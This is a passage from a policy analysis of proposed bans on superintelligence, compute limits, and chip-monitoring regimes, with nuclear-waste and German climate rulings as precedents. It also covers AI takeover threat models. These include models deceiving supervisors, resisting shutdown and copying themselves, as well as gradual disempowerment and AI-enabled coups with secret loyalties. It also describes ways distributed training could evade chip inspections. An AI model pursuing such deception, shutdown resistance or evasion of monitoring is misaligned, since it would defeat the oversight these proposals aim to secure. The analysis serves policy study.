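After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before deploying it. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or disabled. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

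A company could not treat dissolution as a business expense, the way it might treat a $1 million fine under SB 53. But prosecutors may hesitate to seek such a severe penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and its employees had already lost their jobs when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. With that case in mind, a prosecutor might settle with an AI company over a borderline violation instead of trying to dissolve the company. Prosecutors could more easily apply a range of smaller penalties.

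*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to promises they had already made, including OpenAI's promise to "halt further development". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer.

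### How the definition changed in three weeks

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, before they had released its text. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave the bill's first public definition of superintelligence. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release gave a narrower definition, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces.

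| Text | How the system compares with people | Across what |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Press release, 23 September | "exceeds" | "most domains" |
| MIRI researchers' definition | "substantially smarter" | "all cognitive tasks" |

Dropping the word "match" matters because researchers usually call a system that equals people in every area artificial general intelligence (AGI), and reserve "superintelligence" for one that surpasses them. The summary would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. The later wording is closer to ordinary usage, though still broader than the definition that Scher and colleagues use.

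The summary also covered a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, but the release of 23 September does not mention this. Without such a provision, a company might keep a system legal by selling it with poor tools, even though a customer could supply better ones in an afternoon. But the provision would require a court to decide how much work counts as easy.

Each version also bans any system that could disempower humanity, however it performs in ordinary domains. The 3 September version counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment. The later version drops "undermining", which might have covered a model that was merely good at propaganda, and adds the power to "destroy" humanity.

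An earlier bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, also defines superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, its definition combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation. The second condition would exclude a superhuman program that only answers questions. S. 2938 would only have officials study and plan for such a system. The options in the text on Congress.wiki include "potential nationalization".

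### Whether GPT-6 Astra would be illegal

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their first definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said Astra might qualify as AGI. Others disagree. Astra nearly solved ARC Prize's puzzles with OpenAI's own tools, but ARC Prize does not claim the model is AGI.

If Brockman is right, Astra at least matches people across a broad range of domains, so the first definition would have banned it. Even if he is wrong, the first definition might have applied, because "a broad range" does not require every domain. Under the second definition, a model that only matched people would be legal.

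The result then depends heavily on how domains are counted. Suppose the department lists 20 domains and finds that a model exceeds people in nine, equals them in four and falls short in seven. The model would be illegal under the 3 September wording because it matches or exceeds people in 13 domains, but legal under the 23 September wording because it exceeds them in only nine. If an official decided to count mathematics and programming, two of the nine, as three domains each, the same model would exceed people in 13 of 24 domains, which is "most", and would become illegal under the 23 September wording too.

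Neither definition specifies which people to compare the system with. Few adults could find an unknown flaw in a web browser, as Astra did, so Astra would probably outperform a typical adult in most kinds of written work. Compared with the best specialist in each field, it would perform better in far fewer kinds of work. The choice of comparison group probably affects Astra's legal status more than the change of wording does.

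These gaps are more serious in a law that carries prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law for vagueness because judges had to guess how risky an imagined typical version of a crime was. Limiting the 20-year sentence to reckless violations would help, since a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk of breaking the law.

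Requiring developers to submit a plan before development would help more. The department could publish its list of domains, the tests for each and the group of people to compare the model with, then tell a developer whether its project could go ahead. The main offence would then be building without approval or departing from the approved plan, and a court could establish either from documents. A capability definition seems workable for deciding whether to grant a licence, but much less workable for defining a crime.

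### A capability that nobody can safely demonstrate

The second limb is even harder to prove. Testers can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer, but the only complete demonstration that a system can disempower humanity would be for it to do so. A prosecutor who had to prove that capability beyond reasonable doubt could not run such a test.

Officials could instead test whether a model has parts of the ability, such as breaking into networks, copying itself, raising money, deceiving its supervisors and resisting shutdown. Suppose a takeover required all five, and a model managed each in half of its simulated attempts. If the results were independent, it would succeed at all five about 3 per cent of the time. The definition does not specify whether a 3 per cent chance means the system has "sufficient capabilities". The figure might also be far too high, since people would respond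 to the first signs of an attack, or too low, since a developer can run thousands of cooperating copies.

Whether a system could overpower humanity also depends on humanity's defences. A model might be able to take control of poorly protected power grids this year but not next year, after engineers have secured them. It would then become legal without having changed. A legal model could likewise become illegal if governments and armies gave AI systems more access to their networks.

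A licensing authority could handle this uncertainty better than a criminal court, because the applicant would have to show that its system was safe enough. As with the Code of Practice, a model could fail tests for the ability and still have it. The authority would therefore have to choose how much doubt to accept, and a strict one could refuse to license any strong model.

### Defining recursive self-improvement

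Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as happening "without human input". Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill on the subject.

Read strictly, that phrase would cover almost nothing, since an employee's approval of the plan would count as human input. A looser definition could cover any engineer who uses an AI system to fix the code that trains the next model, which is now ordinary work. Khanna would need a definition between these two.

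He would have to settle what counts as building a model. AI systems can write training code, produce training data, design experiments and choose which results to follow, and a ban on one of these tasks might shift the work to another. He would also need to define improvement. A change that halves the cost of training without making the model better still lets the developer do twice as much training for the same money.

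A workable rule might govern a specific decision. It could forbid a company to start a large training run if an AI system had changed the training code and no named employee had reviewed the change. The company's records would show who reviewed what, and a court could decide the case without a theory of intelligence. But an employee could approve 500 changes a day without understanding them, so the law would also need a standard for adequate review. A rule limited to large runs would also miss much of the research, because developers often try new methods in small experiments first.

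### The draft agreement's limits

Scher and colleagues avoid most of these questions by prohibiting the training instead of the resulting system. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The halt in development could last decades, until researchers had found a way to build superintelligence safely.

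The upper limit is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one, and crossing it would be forbidden rather than bring extra duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times as much computation as the limit would allow. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They point out that some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, were only slightly above it. The coalition could revise the limits during negotiations or afterwards.

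The limits look strict when converted into money. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.7 million and one of 10^22 costs about $17,000. The ban would affect many start-ups, and the duty to seek approval would reach university departments. Supporters of a limit this low could not argue, as supporters of the EU and American thresholds can, that it spares everyone except a few rich companies.

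It would also forbid some plainly useful work. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with just over 10^24 operations, and a limit without exceptions would have made that illegal. Exceptions would allow more of this work, but someone would then have to judge which models were harmless, so the coalition would again have to assess capabilities.

The two texts differ in other ways that matter to a court or an inspector.

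| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | People and companies under US law | States, which must control their own developers |
| Main prohibition | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence |
| Approval before training | Plans for advanced systems | Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 operations |
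| Main evidence | Tests of the model and company records | The location and use of AI chips |
| Pressure on violators | Prison, forfeiture, dissolution | Economic sanctions and other pressure by states |

Both drafts let people use most existing systems. This creates a problem for any limit on new training, because anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 can improve a model that is already well above that limit with comparatively little computation. The treaty therefore needs a separate, lower limit on post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

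### Counting chips

Inspectors could check compliance with a compute limit before any dangerous system existed, which is the limit's greatest advantage over a capability ban. They would need to know how many chips a facility has, how fast the chips are and how long they have run. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. An inspector who knew the chips had been available for training for only ten days could rule out a violation without reading any code or trusting the developer.

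Scher and colleagues would have the coalition locate existing AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factories. Nobody could keep chips together outside a monitored facility if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

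At the same 40 per cent utilisation, a single cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to pass 10^22. Someone could therefore use one to evade the approval requirement, but could hardly use it to break the main ban.

A hundred of these clusters working together could break the proposed ban in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data, or 36 days if the connections halved their speed. The chips would cost about $50 million. By 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect had already used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used groups of eight H100s spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, well below the threshold for the ban but above the one for monitoring. The same method would probably be slower for a much larger model, since more data would have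 to travel between sites.

Running the hundred clusters as one would still be illegal, but no single site would look suspicious. Inspectors would have to notice that one buyer, or several buyers acting together, had obtained 1,600 chips. This would be easier with new chips than with those already scattered around the world. The drafters warn that the longer governments wait, the more hardware will spread and the harder an agreement will be to verify.

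Even at a known facility, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted use of an existing model from forbidden training of a new one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because generating attempts at problems looks much like answering customers' queries. A cheating government could generate the attempts in a monitored data centre, then use them to adjust the model on fewer chips elsewhere. The draft would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant controls inside the chips so that later inspections could be less frequent.

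Nuclear testing offers a mixed precedent for setting a numerical limit on something states prefer to hide. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. Other countries can record the seismic waves from a nuclear test, whereas a training run leaves fewer outside signs, mainly electricity use and heat, which other computing also produces.

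### Why a ceiling needs a research ban

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed ceiling would go out of date just as the EU and American thresholds do. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, would use 500 times the limit. The table shows how soon developers could legally build an equally capable model.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until an equal model is legal |
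|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3.5 years |
| Threefold | 5.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 15 years |
| 1.2-fold | 34 years |

The periods in the top half of the table are much too short for a halt meant to last decades. The coalition could keep lowering the ceiling, but at a threefold rate the ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 operations in a little over four years. A permitted cluster of 16 chips can perform that many operations in 18 days, so the coalition would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips, eventually to the sort of computer that a small business owns.

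The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training methods that evade chip monitoring. If the research ban reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the ceiling in this example would last about six times as long. Most of the long-term protection would then come from the research ban, which is much harder to enforce than the ceiling.

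A training run needs thousands of expensive chips, but developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest computer, and the result can fit in a short paper. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to be narrow, but they probably could not stay narrow, because the same research often serves several purposes. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models from human feedback, partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions. The method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A regulator in 2017 could reasonably have classed the work as either safety or capability research.

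The United States has tried to control dangerous ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. AI research would be harder to control, since many more people know how to do it and much of it is public. A treaty might still slow it considerably by closing the large corporate laboratories, where researchers have the chips to test whether an idea works at scale.

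### Lost benefits, rivals and power

The most immediate drawback of a ban is losing the good that better AI might have done. Casar told Roll Call that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, but they think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

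Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year, and that a halt would last 20 years. During the halt, 20 million people would die whom AI could have saved. With eight billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who believes the MIRI researchers' estimates would accept much larger losses, but someone who thinks the probability is already below a quarter of a percent would reject the halt. If the halt merely moved development to secret laboratories, those lives would be lost without lowering the risk.

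Competition from other countries is a bigger problem for the American bill than for the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues want a halt, but their estimates suggest that the Casar and Sanders bill would achieve little by itself.

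The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy and would use measures such as export controls to slow development abroad. Asked about objections to a domestic pause, Casar replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not explain what would happen if China continued development. An American pause could show that the United States was serious about a treaty, but it could also weaken the American negotiating position, because China would have less reason to make concessions in return for a pause it was already getting.

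The treaty's drafters expect the United States and China to bring in other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail. This seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. But the two governments must agree first, and the drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but President Trump says he wants to encourage superintelligence and could veto a ban.

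Enforcement would also give governments great power. Under the bill, one department could stop a company's research, disable its products and seek its dissolution. A President could misuse these powers much as he could the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Sanders replies that otherwise a handful of technology executives will write their own rules. His bill would shift power from them to officials whom Congress and the courts can restrain, though the courts can do so only if judges can review the evidence in time.

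Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control, but think the present course creates more. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. A small council can respond quickly when technology changes, but this one would let the two countries with the most advanced AI industries decide what everyone else may build, while their intelligence agencies searched for chips around the world. Other governments would want the right to inspect American and Chinese data centres on the same terms, and they would have the most leverage to demand it before they joined.

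## Nuclear waste and climate law, two binding rules for the distant future

The MIRI researchers' draft treaty is meant to hold for decades. The United States already has a rule meant to hold for far longer, which limits the radiation that a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, may give a person up to a million years after closure. Germany's Constitutional Court has ordered the legislature to plan for emission cuts due after 2030. Both rules bind a present-day authority and depend on calculating a distant harm from what that authority does now.

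### Advice that Congress made binding

Neptunium-237, one of the substances the government expected to bury at Yucca Mountain, takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, noted in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) that recorded human history covers about 5,000 years.

Congress assigned the Department of Energy to build and run the repository, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide whether to license it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the radiation limits. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told the EPA to set a maximum annual dose for individual members of the public, but it did not specify the dose or how long the limit would apply. Instead, it required the EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings and recommendations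 of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government.

The Academy reported in 1995 that scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, the period over which they expected its geology to remain stable. Some important radiation doses might not reach anyone for several hundred thousand years. The Academy therefore recommended applying the limit at the time of greatest risk, within the period of stability, and found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years.

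The EPA's 2001 rule set a dose limit for only the first 10,000 years. The limit was 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. For later periods, the Energy Department only had to calculate the highest dose and publish it. The EPA argued that projections beyond that point were not reliable enough to regulate by, and that it already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste. The Energy Department said a much longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

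Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the cut-off. The judges accepted that the 1992 wording left the EPA some freedom. They said the case might have been very different if the agency had started from the Academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons, but the EPA had rejected the recommendation outright. The agency now had to write a new standard or ask Congress to let it depart from the recommendation.

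The 1992 clause probably decided the case. In 1987, another appeals court had upheld a 10,000-year period in the EPA's general rules for nuclear waste, but Congress had not required those rules to follow the Academy's findings. For Yucca Mountain, Congress had required the EPA to follow the Academy's findings three years before the Academy published them.

### A looser limit for later generations

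In 2005 the EPA proposed to keep the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and add a limit of 350 millirem from then up to one million years. It based the 350-millirem figure on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley, a town near the site, and Colorado. Most commenters on the figure opposed it, arguing that it was far higher than any earlier standard and unfair to future generations. The EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 100 millirem.

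Someone living 10,001 years after closure could lawfully receive nearly seven times as much radiation from the site as someone living 9,999 years after it. The EPA's main reason for the looser limit was that projections become less certain further into the future. That is a weak argument, because an uncertain forecast can be too low as easily as too high. A better argument is that a very strict limit might rule out a good site because of the least reliable part of the calculation.

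The agency also had to choose between the median and the mean of the model's results. Suppose the Energy Department runs its model 100 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In 95 runs the future person receives 20 millirem a year, and in the other five 4,000. The median of 20 meets the limit of 100, but the mean of 219 exceeds it. The EPA had proposed using the median after 10,000 years, because a few extreme results can dominate a mean. Commenters replied that the median would discount the scenarios with high exposures, and the final rule uses the mean throughout. Any law against catastrophe that relies on a model involves the same choice, because the catastrophe will usually occur in only a few of the runs.

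### Measuring the dose to a person who does not exist

To get a licence, the Energy Department must show that its repository would stay within the limits. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), the government's online code of regulations, sets out how. In outline, the department must:

1. list the events and processes that could affect the repository, such as earthquakes, volcanic activity and a wetter climate, and estimate how likely each one is;
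2. model how radioactive material would escape from the waste packages and travel, mainly through groundwater, to where people live;
3. calculate the yearly dose to a defined person, weighting each scenario by its probability;
4. compare the mean of the projected doses with the limit.

The defined person is the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". This person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area around the site, drinks two litres of well water a day, and has the same diet and way of life as the present residents of Amargosa Valley. The department must survey those residents' habits.

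In 2001 the EPA placed this person about 18 kilometres south of the repository. Nevada objected that people might live closer, where the water could be more contaminated. The EPA answered that groundwater nearer the mountain was too deep for farmers to irrigate with. People there might drink contaminated water but would not grow food with it, so their total dose would be lower. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's choice.

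The Academy had found that nobody could predict human activity more than a few hundred years ahead. The rule therefore requires the department to assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence, while it varies the geology, water and climate. The department must also assume that people looking for groundwater drill a single borehole through a decayed waste package, using today's methods, and do not seal the hole carefully. The resulting doses must stay within the same limits.

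The department can leave out any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in a given year. An event at that cut-off has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years and about a 1 in 100 chance over a million years, so extending the period without changing the cut-off made the test somewhat less thorough than it looks.

### A forecast that nobody can check

Nobody now alive will learn whether the calculation was right, and if the dose in the year 400,000 turns out to be 500 millirem, the Energy Department will no longer exist to be fined. The EPA itself warned in 2001 that projections over such periods are not meaningful just because a model can produce them. In 2008 it acknowledged that international guidance gives numerical doses less weight the further ahead they lie, and discourages comparing them with a strict limit.

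The rule requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance rather than proof, and the definition states that absolute proof is impossible because long-term performance is uncertain. The NRC must be satisfied on the full record before it. The department may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to measure, and it must consider the full range of reasonable values, not only the extremes. Nevada challenged the NRC's use of this standard in the 2004 case and lost.

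This is a good answer to the objection that the rule is unenforceable. The NRC only has to decide whether to grant a licence, which it can do by examining the data, the assumptions and the arithmetic. Scientists can test parts of the model now, for example by measuring how fast a metal corrodes. But they cannot test the whole model over the period that matters, so even a careful licensing decision could rest on a mistake that everyone shares.

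### The carbon budget before Germany's Constitutional Court

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set annual emission limits until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. A group of people, some of them children, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law did too little.

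Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) interpreted this as a duty to reach climate neutrality. The court took the temperature limit from the Federal Climate Change Act, which relied on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.

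Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so a temperature limit can be converted into a carbon budget, the amount that they can still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, had calculated Germany's share of this budget by population. For a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, the country could emit 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards.

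The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, and carbon dioxide made up about 88 per cent of German emissions:

*7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes*

That would leave about half a gigatonne, which the court expected to last barely a year after 2030. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so ending them suddenly would restrict nearly every freedom the constitution protects.

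The court did not enforce the budget as a limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose global figures the Advisory Council had used, put the uncertainty about the climate's response alone at 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its budget. The judges therefore found that the emissions allowed until 2030 did not breach Article 20a. But they held that legislators must take even uncertain estimates into account if they are sufficiently reliable and point to serious or irreversible harm.

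The Federal Constitutional Court did find a narrower breach: the Act let the present generation use most of the emissions budget without a proper plan for what would follow, which endangered the complainants' future freedom. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the legislature had until 31 December 2022 to specify how it would adjust the emissions targets for later years.

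The court defended restricting an elected parliament on the basis of such an uncertain number by saying that Article 20a exists partly because election cycles favour short-term concerns and future generations have no voice in present politics. It also rejected the argument that Germany, with about 2 per cent of the world's emissions, could not stop climate change alone. Germanwatch, a campaign group, notes that the ruling suggested a budget approach without making it binding. The Bundestag took up a revised Climate Act in June 2021, well before the deadline.

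### What made these rules workable

The American rule specifies when the NRC must refuse a licence, and the German order required the legislature to set targets by a deadline. Rather than simply forbidding the distant harm, each rule bound a named institution that controlled a present act, either burying waste or permitting emissions, and a court could review what that institution did.

Both also rely on a physical quantity. A millirem or a tonne of carbon dioxide will mean the same in any century, whereas the meaning of a phrase such as "serious harm to society" depends on who interprets it. The quantity is useful only because experts broadly accept a causal model connecting it to the present act. That model need not be precise. The German judges used a budget that could have been wrong by more than half. They relied on it to require planning but would not use it to strike down the emission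 amounts themselves.

Where no accepted model existed, the EPA used an assumption instead. It could assume that society would stay constant because the rule was about radiation. That assumption would not work for an AI outcome in which society itself changes.

Someone alive also had to be able to sue. Ed Goedhart, who lived 18 miles from Yucca Mountain, could challenge the EPA's rule even though radiation might not reach his community for thousands of years. The D.C. Circuit held that the plan to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste near his home was harm enough. In the German case, the complainants could expect to live through the restrictions after 2030, but the court turned away two environmental associations that wanted to sue as "advocates of nature". People in the distant future benefited from both cases because their interests overlapped with those of someone who could already sue.

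### The repository that was never built

Both sides claimed success after the 2004 ruling. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* quotes the Energy Secretary as "pleased" that the challenges to the choice of site had failed, and Nevada's attorney general as saying that the project was "stopped in its tracks". The Energy Department applied for a licence in June 2008, a few months before the EPA finished its revised rule. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding the project. The million-year standard was still in force in July 2026, but there was no repository to which it applied.

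Political opposition, especially from Nevada, probably did more to stop the project than the dose limit. But the rule could not have helped, because it applies only if the Energy Department wants to open a repository, and the department can comply by never opening one. Meanwhile, the waste stays near people alive now. The D.C. Circuit counted more than 100 temporary storage sites in 39 states, with over 161 million people living within 75 miles of one. The U.S. Court of Appeals (2012) later noted that most spent fuel would remain in cooling pools until a permanent solution existed, and that the total might reach 150,000 metric tons by 2050. To deal with that danger, Congress would have had to require the department to open a safe repository by a certain date, and the department would have needed the money and political support to do it.

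## Gradual disempowerment, an outcome with no single incident

The EPA's million-year rule for Yucca Mountain depends on the assumption that society will stay as it is. Some researchers worry that AI could gradually change society until people have hardly any say in how it runs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if no company broke a law and every AI system did what its owner asked.

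### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: these institutions cannot work without people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers who obey and citizens who mostly follow the law without coercion. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse to shoot. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses have to pay workers and please customers.

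If AI systems supplied the labour, the tax revenue and the guards, that dependence would weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less to gain from educating its citizens or listening to them. Political scientists see something similar in "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other resources and can ignore people they don't need to tax. Competition would also push institutions to rely less on people, since a company or army that kept people in charge might lose to one that didn't.

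Culture has a comparable safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how badly its human followers fared.

The economy, culture and the state could each make the others' drift worse, so a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people who had lost their economic power would then depend on the state for their living just when it had stopped depending on them. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

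People might become much richer during gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure even basic needs. Most of the legal difficulty already arises in relative disempowerment, where nobody has an injury to report.

### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people would still own the capital if AI did all the work. Income would go to the owners of companies and computers, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose influence, but he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose theirs, as long as their AI systems told them the truth. He guesses that everyone losing power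 despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership is probably less secure than this suggests, because it lasts only while a state enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no wages to rebuild from, unlike a worker who loses her savings. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

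Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King decides neither the tax rates nor how the government spends the money. But English kings knew they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. The example therefore doesn't show that such a loss would go unnoticed or uncontested.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) turns this into a general criticism of gradual scenarios. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people would organise, resist and change course, perhaps violently, and the expectation of powerful AI could be enough to set this off. That makes a smooth decline less likely. His criticism is a weaker argument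 against legislating, since law is one way a society resists.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well institutions serve people now. Both points matter to drafters because a law that simply preserved human decision-making would also preserve its faults.

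The evidence so far is suggestive at best. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than the research supports when it argues that the harm is no longer speculative because recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants, and suggests that the early competition will be between people working alone and people working with AI. If those working with AI win but their work reflects their values less well, important work could drift away from those values before any AI system acts alone.

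### Rule by a few, and values that cannot change

Davidson's objection points to an outcome that may be just as bad for most people. In 2025 he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. A head of state might build an automated army loyal only to him. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems it sold to the government, or a few executives might keep the most capable models for themselves.

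A related fear is lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which developers trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, when many people accepted moral views that later generations rejected. If those systems had later run schools, courts and the press, they might have kept those views in place.

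A ban on lock-in would be too broad. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes human dignity or democracy, and most Germans regard this as a protection. A drafter would have to distinguish rules that preserve people's ability to change their minds from rules that entrench one generation's opinions.

Lock-in could also make vast suffering permanent. Suppose that automated farms raised tens of billions of animals a year in painful conditions, and that the companies and AI systems running them could block any reform. Or suppose that AI systems could themselves suffer and far outnumbered humans. American frontier laws count deaths of and injuries to "people", so neither harm would count under them. Nobody knows how to prove that a computer program suffers, and an animal cannot sue. Article 20a of the German constitution, the clause behind the climate ruling, has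 also protected animals since 2002. It gives the state a duty to protect them, which avoids the question of whether an animal can hold rights.

### What the American definition leaves out

The shared American definition of catastrophic risk counts casualties and property damage from a "single incident", but gradual disempowerment may involve no incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent causes it and no defining event marks it. Losing one's job, bargaining power or influence over a government is neither an injury nor damage to property. According to the text from the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act also excludes a fall in the value of company shares from its definition of property.

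A coup would be easier to date, but it might not meet the definition either. If a model operated armed drones under a general's close direction and they killed 500 protesters with ordinary bullets, the model would not have helped with a listed weapon, acted without human oversight or evaded anyone's control. The definition treats human control as a safeguard, so it may not cover a coup, where the danger comes from the person in control.

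The FRONTIER Act also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since without it a developer supplying the armed forces might have to treat every planned airstrike as a catastrophic risk. California has the same exclusion, which the legislature added by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

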